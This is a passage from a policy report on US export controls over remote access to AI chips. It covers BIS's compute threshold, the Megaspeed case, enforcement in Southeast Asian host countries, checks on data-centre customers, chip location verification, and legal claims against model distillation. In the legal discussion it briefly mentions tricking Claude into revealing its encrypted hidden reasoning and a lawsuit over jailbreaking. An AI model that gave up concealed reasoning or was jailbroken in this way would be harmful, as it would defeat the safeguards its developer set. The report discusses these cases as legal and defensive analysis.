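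A lab also cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several buildings that operate as one, because the section adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that pool their machines over a network, shift work between them and keep copies of the same data. But a lab might rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators and run different experiments on each group. Those facilities may not count as linked, and each operator might not know about the other three.

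The licence requirement can also arise after the sale. The EAR treat a change in an item's use within the same foreign country as a transfer. If the Japanese operator bought its chips to serve local hospitals and a year later leased 1,000 of them to the Beijing lab, it would then need a licence, even though the chips had not moved. The rule applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that had no part in the original purchase.

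Foreign-made equipment normally falls outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. Section 744.24 has no such minimum. A $10 million system containing $2 million of covered American chips would normally be exempt, but under this section it needs a licence if the seller knows it will serve a restricted company above the threshold.

A Chinese lab could apparently still rent chips in a US data centre without a licence. The section applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American operator that buys chips for a data centre in Texas makes none of these. However, BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located". The Commerce Department's unfinished January 2024 proposal for customer checks would have applied to such rentals.

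### Licences, exceptions and deadlines

BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still applies to chips a Chinese company wants to own abroad. A Beijing lab therefore has a better chance, at least on paper, of renting Blackwell chips in Japan than of buying them for its own building there.

The rule exempts only one type of use, commercial recommender systems, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exception will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train a language model. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs large recommender systems and also develops chatbots. An operator that rented ByteDance 5,000 chips for recommendations would need a way to check that the company was not using them for anything else.

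Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will not automatically break the rule, but they will "face future export restrictions", which might prevent them from buying their next generation of chips. BIS seems to have chosen this indirect threat because continuing a service involves no new shipment, and whether Commerce has authority over such a service is a separate legal question.

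Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, about a month before the licence deadline, so operators will have to prepare their applications before they know whether BIS will change the terms. The rule also allows chips that were already in transit on 19 November to complete their journey by 21 December if they meet certain conditions.

### How many chips the threshold allows

An operator can find a chip's TPP by multiplying its advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the size in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, not counting a speed-up that works only on data with many zeros.

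1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has the same TPP, because Nvidia improved its memory and left its arithmetic speed unchanged. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers:

| Chip | Speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 on 8-bit numbers | 15,832 | About 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 on 8-bit numbers | 36,000 | About 333 |
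| Rubin | 35,000 on 4-bit numbers | 140,000 | About 86 |

The figure for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, uses the training speed that Nvidia announced in January 2026. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so a customer could exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with its second rack. Operators that associate this threshold with a large cluster may not expect two racks to exceed it.

### Whose computing counts

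The threshold seems to measure the computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" restricted companies, as BIS puts it, rather than the size of the whole data centre. An operator with 50,000 chips should not need a licence just because it has one small Chinese customer.

It is less clear whether the operator must add up the computing it provides to all its restricted customers or may count each customer separately. BIS's explanation of the rule refers once to computing for "an entity" and elsewhere to computing for "companies". Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to an entity. Morrison Foerster describes it as access at a single data centre or across linked ones, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

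Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same operator. Each uses about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they use 14.2 million, which is over it. If BIS adds up their use, the operator needs a licence because of the third customer, even if that customer is a games studio. If BIS counts them separately, a lab could try to split its work among companies that appear unrelated, although the ultimate-parent test would prevent this wherever the operator could trace the ownership.

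A cautious operator will use the combined figure, which is the stricter count, until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comment.

### What a lab could do below the threshold

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same arithmetic speed on the small numbers used for AI training. A lab that stayed just under the threshold could have done the same work in about five months:

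2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 758 chips ≈ 3,680 hours ≈ 153 days

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, and needed roughly 57 days. Newer chips would not change the 153-day estimate much, because the threshold limits total speed, so a lab would have fewer, faster chips. The estimate assumes equal efficiency throughout and covers only V3's official training run. The experiments beforehand would have needed further months.

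The same method gives very different answers for other kinds of training:

| Training job | Chip-hours | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in the *s1* experiment | About 7 | Under a minute, in theory |
| Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 | About 147,000 | 8 days |
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | 153 days |
| A run ten times as large as V3's | 27,880,000 | More than 4 years |

DeepSeek said in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper that it used 512 H800s for this stage of training. Those chips total about 8.1 million TPP, so DeepSeek could have rented all of them without reaching the threshold.

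These figures suggest that the rule seriously hinders training a large model from scratch but barely hinders distillation, because fine-tuning a finished model on Claude's answers takes much less computing. A lab could pretrain a model on chips in China, then rent a few hundred chips abroad for the distillation. The rule could still slow such a lab if it lacked enough chips in China for pretraining.

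### High or low, and training or all use

BIS could have set the threshold lower. At 1,000,000 TPP, a lab could rent only 63 H100s at one data centre without a licence, and the work that turned V3 into R1 would take about 97 days. The *s1* fine-tuning would still take only seven minutes. Any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would allow small-scale distillation. A very low threshold would also require operators to investigate many small customers, such as a Chinese-owned design studio that rents 64 chips to render animations.

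A higher threshold would exempt more businesses from licensing but let labs train larger models. With a threshold of 32 million TPP, DeepSeek could have trained V3 abroad at its original speed without a licence.

Any fixed threshold will also become outdated, so BIS will probably have to revise it regularly. As chips become faster, the threshold will apply to smaller orders, including some from customers with no interest in training large models, which will strengthen the case for raising it. But labs will also get better models from the same computing power as training methods improve, which will strengthen the case for lowering it.

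The threshold limits how much computing a lab can use at one time, so a lab can compensate by training longer. A limit on the total operations in a training run would prevent this. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights used such a total, 10^26 operations. A cluster at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, using 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would take about ten years to perform that many. But an operator can count the chips it rents out much more easily than it can work out which jobs belong to the same model.

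BIS also had to decide whether to control training alone or all uses. The section also applies to running finished models. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it used an average of about 1,800 H800s over a day to serve its V3 and R1 models. That would be more than twice the threshold if the chips were in one foreign data centre. A control on training alone would leave such services unrestricted but would harm fewer ordinary customers.

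Training a model is hard to distinguish from using one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and generating those attempts involves the same kind of computation as answering users' questions. So does generating synthetic training data. To tell training and use apart, a data centre operator would have to monitor its customers' work closely, which many legitimate customers would resent. Controlling all uses is cruder but easier to enforce.

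### Adding a conduct test through licences

The headquarters test is easy for data centre operators to apply because they can look up who owns a customer, but the result does not depend on what the customer has done. A Chinese drug company needs permission to rent 800 H100s, while a French lab that distilled Claude can rent 8,000 in Japan without it.

BIS could still consider conduct when deciding whether to grant a licence, because case-by-case review lets it weigh almost anything relevant to national security or foreign policy. It already uses licences to regulate what happens in a data centre after the chips arrive. Its policy on H200-class chips, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires buyers in China to screen their remote users.

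A licence for rented computing could work similarly. The operator would apply to serve a named lab and submit the lab's declaration that it does not train on the outputs of closed American models without permission. BIS would check the declaration against information from American AI companies and the security agencies. If it approved the application, it could limit the amount of computing, require regular reports, and make the operator end the service if BIS withdrew the licence. This would give labs a reason to give up distillation.

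The operator could report how many chips the lab used and for how long, but it could not recognise Claude's answers among billions of other sentences. Evidence that the lab broke the usage terms would still have to come from the account records of American companies, some of which compete with the lab. A false declaration would at least simplify the case, because making a false statement to BIS is itself an offence.

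Much of the risk would fall on the data centre's operator, which could lose a customer it had partly built the centre for because of a secret accusation. The operator would probably charge more to cover that risk or prefer other tenants. BIS could reduce the risk by giving the operator notice and a short period to wind down the service, though a lab could use that period to finish a training run.

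The approach also depends on BIS approving some licence applications. If it refuses every Chinese lab, a lab that stops distilling gains nothing. The French lab does not need a licence, so the approach would not affect it. To include it, BIS would have to extend section 744.24 to labs it had named for distillation, perhaps using the public list that H.R. 8283 would create.

### Criticisms of the rule

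Critics have questioned how the rule was written. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has the engineers and licensing officers who know how chip controls work, so there is some reason to worry about how well the rule was drafted.

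The arrangement followed a dispute within the administration. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Supporters of the rule could reasonably answer that if Commerce was reluctant to act, another department had to take the lead in writing it, but the rule's threshold is still unclear.

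BIS also put the rule into force without first asking for comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do so. The usual justification is that advance notice would let companies rush through the deals a rule is meant to prevent. This is persuasive for new chip shipments but weaker for questions such as how to count linked data centres, which BIS could have discussed with operators earlier without revealing when the rule would take effect.

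The cost to cloud companies may be large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure dates from only about two weeks after the rule took effect, and some of the delayed deals may resume once operators have licences. Defenders of the rule would say that losing Chinese AI labs as customers is its purpose, but they cannot say that about lost sales to the drug company or business that operators turn away because they are unsure how to count it.

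The dispute over whether earlier rentals were lawful also creates a problem for data centres that served Chinese customers before November. Morrison Foerster advises companies to review their exposure to enforcement. An operator applying for a licence by February will have to describe its existing service to BIS, which could later accuse it of breaking the rules. BIS could encourage applications by promising not to use them as evidence about earlier rentals, except in cases of deliberate deceit.

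## Enforcing the rules in the countries that host the data centres

Most deals covered by the November 2026 rule take place outside the United States. For example, a Malaysian operator might buy servers made in Taiwan, install them in the Malaysian state of Johor, and rent them to a company registered in Singapore. US officials cannot search any of these companies' premises without local consent, so they rely heavily on sellers, data-centre operators and host governments.

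### A licence for five countries

Besides restricting rentals by Chinese companies, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to a user or use that US law does not permit. The requirement depends on the destination, so in principle it covers a Malaysian bank with no Chinese owner or customer that wants a few dozen chips to detect fraud. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores an older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which the EAR define by national-security and missile concerns. Group D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

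Chips for a company headquartered in the United States, or with its ultimate parent there, do not need the five-country licence if the seller reports the shipment. The company still needs a remote-access licence if it rents more than the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. For a data centre in Malaysia, the two requirements combine as follows:

| Who buys the chips, and for whom | Five-country licence | Remote-access licence |
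|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company, for Malaysian banks | No, if the seller reports the shipment | No |
| A US cloud company, with 1,000 H100s for a Beijing lab | No, if the seller reports the shipment | Yes |
| A Malaysian operator, for Malaysian banks | Yes | No |
| A Malaysian operator, with 1,000 H100s for a Beijing lab | Yes | Yes |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waited for permission to buy the same chips for the same kind of customer. BIS has a security reason for the difference, since it can fine an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one.

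The Secretary of Commerce can extend the requirement to more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. If Chinese tenants moved to the Philippines, for instance, BIS could apply it there. That possibility may discourage investors from building data centres in countries not yet covered.

BIS also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their status in the US export-control system. It may put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS's summary of the rule does not define toleration, and US officials could find it hard to distinguish a government with too few inspectors from one that ignores evasion on purpose.

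### The Megaspeed investigation

The first prominent test of enforcement in the region began two years before the rule. The Department of Justice (2026) gave the timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

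Accounts of the handover differ. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that the department's leaders had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the pause followed a request from prosecutors. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, observes that it presents the transfer as the normal step after an inspection. Prosecutors often ask regulators to stand back from a criminal case, so the official account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Commerce waited so long to restrict Megaspeed.

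BIS did not need to charge Megaspeed with anything to put it on the Entity List, but took 17 months after the inspection to do so. Until then, the main known barrier to Megaspeed buying chips was Nvidia's refusal to sell to it, which did not bind other suppliers. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) includes a photograph from 22 October of a large data centre that Megaspeed was building at Kota Tinggi in Johor. Senator Maria Cantwell challenged Commerce's handling of the case, according to *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026).

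BIS announced the listing on 23 November, as Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported. It named seven companies, which now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives their names and locations from the text of the listing:

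- Singapore: Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions.
- Malaysia: MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.
- Thailand: Megaspeed (Thailand).

Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to the news reports that Bot Mutiny cites, although the listing does not name its parent.

### What BIS stated, and what others reported

BIS based the listings on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips and computers. It did not say that any diversion had happened, or identify any chips that had reached the wrong user. The full headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) goes further, giving the reason as "China Chip Diversion".

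The more specific claims come from the press. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), a weaker source, mentions billion-dollar prepayments for AI computing. If both reports are right, Alibaba rented a great deal of computing power through companies in Southeast Asia, but the reports do not show that anyone shipped chips to China. BIS and some trade lawyers disagree about whether such a rental was itself unlawful before 19 November.

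Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake, denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal means to protect itself. Megaspeed has also denied breaking the law. It told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation. As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

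None of BIS's stated reasons for listing Apex concerns distillation. Anthropic had accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, but giving up distillation would not address BIS's concern.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most to lose. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, Mustaffa (2026) reported that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders were reassessing their risks. Projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI computing are the most exposed.

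Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The requirement is aimed at smuggling and does not restrict remote access, because chips rented remotely stay in Malaysia.

On 24 November, the day after BIS announced the listings, Malaysia's trade ministry said the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would write to every data-centre operator in the country. The letter would advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*).

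The advice came quickly, but it covered only seven companies and did not tell operators to turn away other Chinese tenants, so an unlisted company could take over Speedmatrix's role. The wording also fits Malaysia's long-standing view of foreign sanctions. In May 2024 its home minister told a visiting US Treasury delegation that Malaysia recognises only sanctions imposed by the United Nations Security Council. The government can help Washington by warning operators about the commercial risk of dealing with listed companies, without accepting that American law applies in Johor.

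The five-country licence is harder to reconcile with that position. It lets an American agency decide whether a Malaysian company may equip a data centre for Malaysian customers, even when everyone involved has complied with Malaysian law.

The ministry counted only two of the seven companies as Malaysian, but BIS also listed a third, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia. "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, and Faisal counts Indonesia among the countries where the seven are based. An operator that checked only the companies its own government counted as local could miss PT Megaspeed.

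### Singapore and the other hosts

Singapore first said only that it was studying the details of the rule. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was more definite about Megaspeed, saying Singapore did not want companies to use the country "as a conduit" around American export controls. But he stressed that Singapore was investigating possible breaches of its own laws, separately from the United States. According to ChinaTechNews, Wong said an earlier inquiry into Alice Huang had found no basis for prosecution because the chips had only passed through Singapore. Singapore has asked the US authorities for more information.

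Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce another state's unilateral export controls, though they expected companies to take those controls into account. Prosecutors therefore need a breach of local law, usually some form of deception. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Fraud charges work against a smuggler who lies about the destination, but they are much less useful against a company that openly buys servers, keeps them where it said it would and rents them to a Chinese customer, since it may not have lied to anyone.

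News coverage has concentrated on these two governments, but Indonesia and Thailand compete with them for the same investment. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes billions of dollars in pledges to the region from American and Chinese technology companies, which want land and electricity there. Brazil is outside the region, and may have been included because TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is based in Beijing, announced a very large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará in December 2025.

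### Operators look for American tenants

Data-centre operators reacted to the rule faster than governments did. Within a week of it taking effect, rental prices for Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, were falling. The head of the computing broker Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US", according to a Bloomberg report described in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). An American tenant doesn't count towards the remote-access threshold. The operator may also not need the five-country licence, because Morrison Foerster reads the exclusion as covering American end users as well as American buyers.

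There may not be enough such tenants. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that large American technology companies build much of their own capacity and fund it from their own cash flow, bonds and private loans, while Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. She expects the region's financiers to be among the losers.

Cheaper computing helps local start-ups and universities. It also weakens enforcement, because an operator with loan repayments due and half its chips idle has a strong reason not to vet new customers closely.

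### What an operator has to check

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that controls on remote access will require "know your customer" checks similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. A data centre operator would first identify a customer's ultimate parent company, then ask about resellers, look at how the customer uses the chips, watch for changes and keep records.

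**Ultimate parent.** The operator asks for company documents and traces each shareholder upwards until it finds who is in control. This works for a declared subsidiary of Alibaba, but a determined customer can put other people's names on the documents. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described a Chinese company that rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It signed at first through a Singapore subsidiary. When suppliers began to check more closely, it set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A server of this kind usually holds eight chips, so if they were H100s the rental would have been more than three times the present threshold:

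300 servers × 8 chips × 15,832 TPP ≈ 38 million TPP

Company registers are of limited help. Singapore requires companies to record who controls them, but only public agencies can see that information, so a private data centre operator has to rely on what its customer tells it.

The law on buyers' ownership has confused sellers. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a possible 18-month enforcement gap before BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on buyers with Chinese parent companies, although Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

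The owner of a data centre often does not own the chips inside it, and the chips' owner may rent them to a broker with its own customers. In the arrangement reported in Johor, YTL provided the data centre, Speedmatrix ran the chips and Alibaba used them. A landlord in that position might know only the name of its direct tenant. It can require tenants by contract to disclose their customers, but brokers regard customer lists as trade secrets and may refuse, and a dishonest broker can supply a false list. The landlord could still ask for an independent audit, but this would add cost, and a small operator might not be able to insist on one.

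A data centre operator knows how many chips a customer has rented and how much electricity they consume. But if the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, the operator usually cannot see what the chips are used for or who is ultimately using them. Network traffic offers some clues, such as regular connections from Beijing, but a customer can route those connections through another country. In the case that *The Wall Street Journal* described, engineers flew to Malaysia with the training data on hard drives in their suitcases, so monitoring internet traffic would not have detected the transfer.

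A customer that passes every check when it signs up may later need a licence. Suppose a Chinese games company rents 700 H100s, which total about 11.1 million TPP. If it automatically adds 60 more during a busy weekend, the total reaches 12.03 million and crosses the threshold. An operator can prevent this by setting a fixed limit in its booking software. Changes of ownership are harder to detect. A Chinese group could buy a Singapore start-up that already rents 2,000 chips, and the operator might not find out until its next customer review. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, but the operator would still depend on public announcements or the customer's honesty.

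**Records.** The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud providers to expect documentation of individual transactions as well as customer verification. Useful records would include ownership documents, resellers' declarations and a log of how many chips each customer had at any time. But the operator writes these records itself, and a dishonest one could under-report a large tenant. BIS also cannot simply send agents into a Malaysian office to copy them. Its practical power is to refuse the operator's next licence, which is a strong threat only while the operator still wants more chips.

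The checks still have some value despite these weaknesses. A lab can easily defeat one of them, but defeating them all requires false owners, a cooperative reseller and staff who keep the secret. Large labs also have a lot to lose if a leak exposes them. The checks fail most easily when the operator is in on the arrangement, in which case a better questionnaire will not help.

### Verifying where a chip is

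The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they could be exported. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which proves that the reply came from that particular chip. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

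4 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 400 km

The division by two accounts for the round trip. Even at the full speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be only 600 kilometres. China's southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply over fibre from there would take about 20 milliseconds, so a fast reply rules out China.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because network congestion also delays replies. The method needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips, and it works only if each chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could have another device in Johor reply in its place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so BIS would need a rule about how long a chip may go without replying before someone investigates. Regular maintenance and secure sites with no internet connection would cause false alarms.

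Location verification cannot identify a remote user. If Alibaba rents a chip in Johor, the check gives the same result as it would if a Malaysian hospital were using the chip. The method can confirm that an operator still has the chips it bought, and it would have helped establish whether Megaspeed's chips were where the company said they were. But it would do almost nothing to enforce the remote-access rule, and by making smuggling riskier, it could increase demand for rented chips.

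Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, so the method is technically realistic for at least some recent chips. The chip-tracking measure in December's defence bill appears to be based on the Chip Security Act, but the measure had not become law by 8 December 2026.

### How much BIS can inspect

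Enforcement also depends on how many people BIS can send abroad. In recent years the bureau has had roughly 500 to 600 staff to cover everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) rightly raises BIS's capacity as a problem, because four of the five newly restricted countries are in that officer's region.

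The Department of Justice says that under President Trump, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that Commerce's export-control penalties have risen eighteenfold compared with those of the Biden administration. These cases are substantial, but they concern chips that allegedly went to the wrong place, which an inspector can check by looking for the chips. To investigate a rental, the inspector would have to find out who was using the chips, which takes contracts, payment records and usually someone willing to talk.

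The new licence requirement will give the same bureau many more applications to review. Every local company in the five countries that buys advanced chips, including the Malaysian bank, may need a licence, and officials reviewing those applications will not be free to look for disguised labs.

BIS can make better use of its small staff by starting with the sellers. Relatively few companies assemble AI servers, and their shipment records show which operators have bought enough chips to exceed the threshold. Officials could compare those records with each operator's licence applications and concentrate on data centres whose declared customers seem too small for the number of chips installed. They would still need permission from Malaysia or Singapore to enter a data centre there, which is a practical reason to be careful about threatening import restrictions. A cooperative government can open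 a company register or send its own officers, as Singapore did at Megaspeed in June 2025.

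## Testing the restrictions against US and international law

Alibaba has promised to use every legal means against the listing of its subsidiary Apex, but it has few under American law. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a restriction with a weak legal basis can last for years. Legal doubts matter most for penalties that depend on a particular finding, such as theft, and for attempts to control a service under a law written for goods.

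### Whether distillation is theft

The courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation breaks trade secret law, although the House bill on the practice has "theft" in its title. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, told *The New York Times* in June 2026 that the legality of distillation was unclear, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026). Much depends on how the lab got into the model and which contracts or statutes limited its access, as *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out.

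Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others don't know it. Acquiring a trade secret is unlawful only if done by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made). A closed model's weights could easily qualify as a trade secret, but a distiller never obtains them.

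Supporters of a trade secret claim therefore define the secret more broadly. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes the theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner offers only through controlled access. Under this theory, a customer who accepts the terms and then extracts answers in bulk is not an ordinary reverse engineer.

AI companies sell those answers to the public, which makes a trade secret claim difficult. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, considers such a claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts as the labs describe them. The company would also have to prove a technically complex link between the extracted answers and the new model's abilities, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

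The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor's hired hacker used a bot to take more than 43 million quotes from an insurance website. Although anyone could look up a quote there for free, the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could be improper, because a bot can collect far more than any person could. An AI company could make the same argument about millions of prompts. But the bot copied a large part of an existing database, whereas Claude writes its answers on request and a distiller copies none of its weights. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* draws a similar distinction and mentions a more recent suit over jailbreaking that settled before a court ruled.

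A claim over Claude's hidden reasoning looks stronger than one over its answers. Anthropic encrypts that reasoning and does not sell it in readable form, so a person who tricks Claude into printing it has obtained something the company kept secret. Anthropic's October safeguards may therefore have improved its legal position as well as its defences.

Copyright offers less, because American law protects only works with a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by a machine. CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* concludes that this rule makes it hard to claim copyright in a model's outputs. If a programmer writes part of a program and Claude writes the rest, the programmer may own the copyright in the human part, but Anthropic does not. Even if rights in the output exist, OpenAI's business terms give them to the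 customer. It is also harder to claim that the student model itself is a copy, because it may have a different architecture from its teacher, as Hulse, Newby and colleagues observe in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

The weakness of copyright could also damage the contract claim. The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contracts are a matter of state law. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York relied on this principle to reject a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago ruled that a company could enforce a licence restricting commercial use of its telephone listings, although the listings had no copyright. A promise not to train a competing model seems closer to *ProCD*,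 because it restricts what a customer does with the answers and does not simply forbid copying, but an AI company still cannot be certain of winning a contract claim.

### Computer fraud after *Van Buren*

The legal argument based on the fraudulent accounts is stronger than the one based on the copied answers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access.

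*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by misusing information that is open to them. A customer whom OpenAI knowingly accepts therefore probably doesn't break the Act by training a rival model on the answers.

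Anthropic's position is stronger because it bars Chinese labs from using its models at all. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled against a company that kept collecting data after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A lab that opens new accounts each time Anthropic closes its old ones is doing much the same thing.

The accused lab would answer that Anthropic sells accounts to the public and that a false name only breaks its terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the Act by opening fictitious accounts on job websites. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a written ban can make a computer off limits or whether the owner needs a technical barrier. Anthropic can point to both a written ban and a technical barrier,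 but its case would be weaker against a lab whose accounts it had never detected and closed.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks false identities could support a claim, and the Center for Data Innovation considers violations likely in campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Prosecution is impractical either way because most of the suspects are in China. A civil judgment against a reseller with offices or property in the United States would be easier to enforce, but the suit would entitle the reseller to request Anthropic's account records, which the company has so far kept private.

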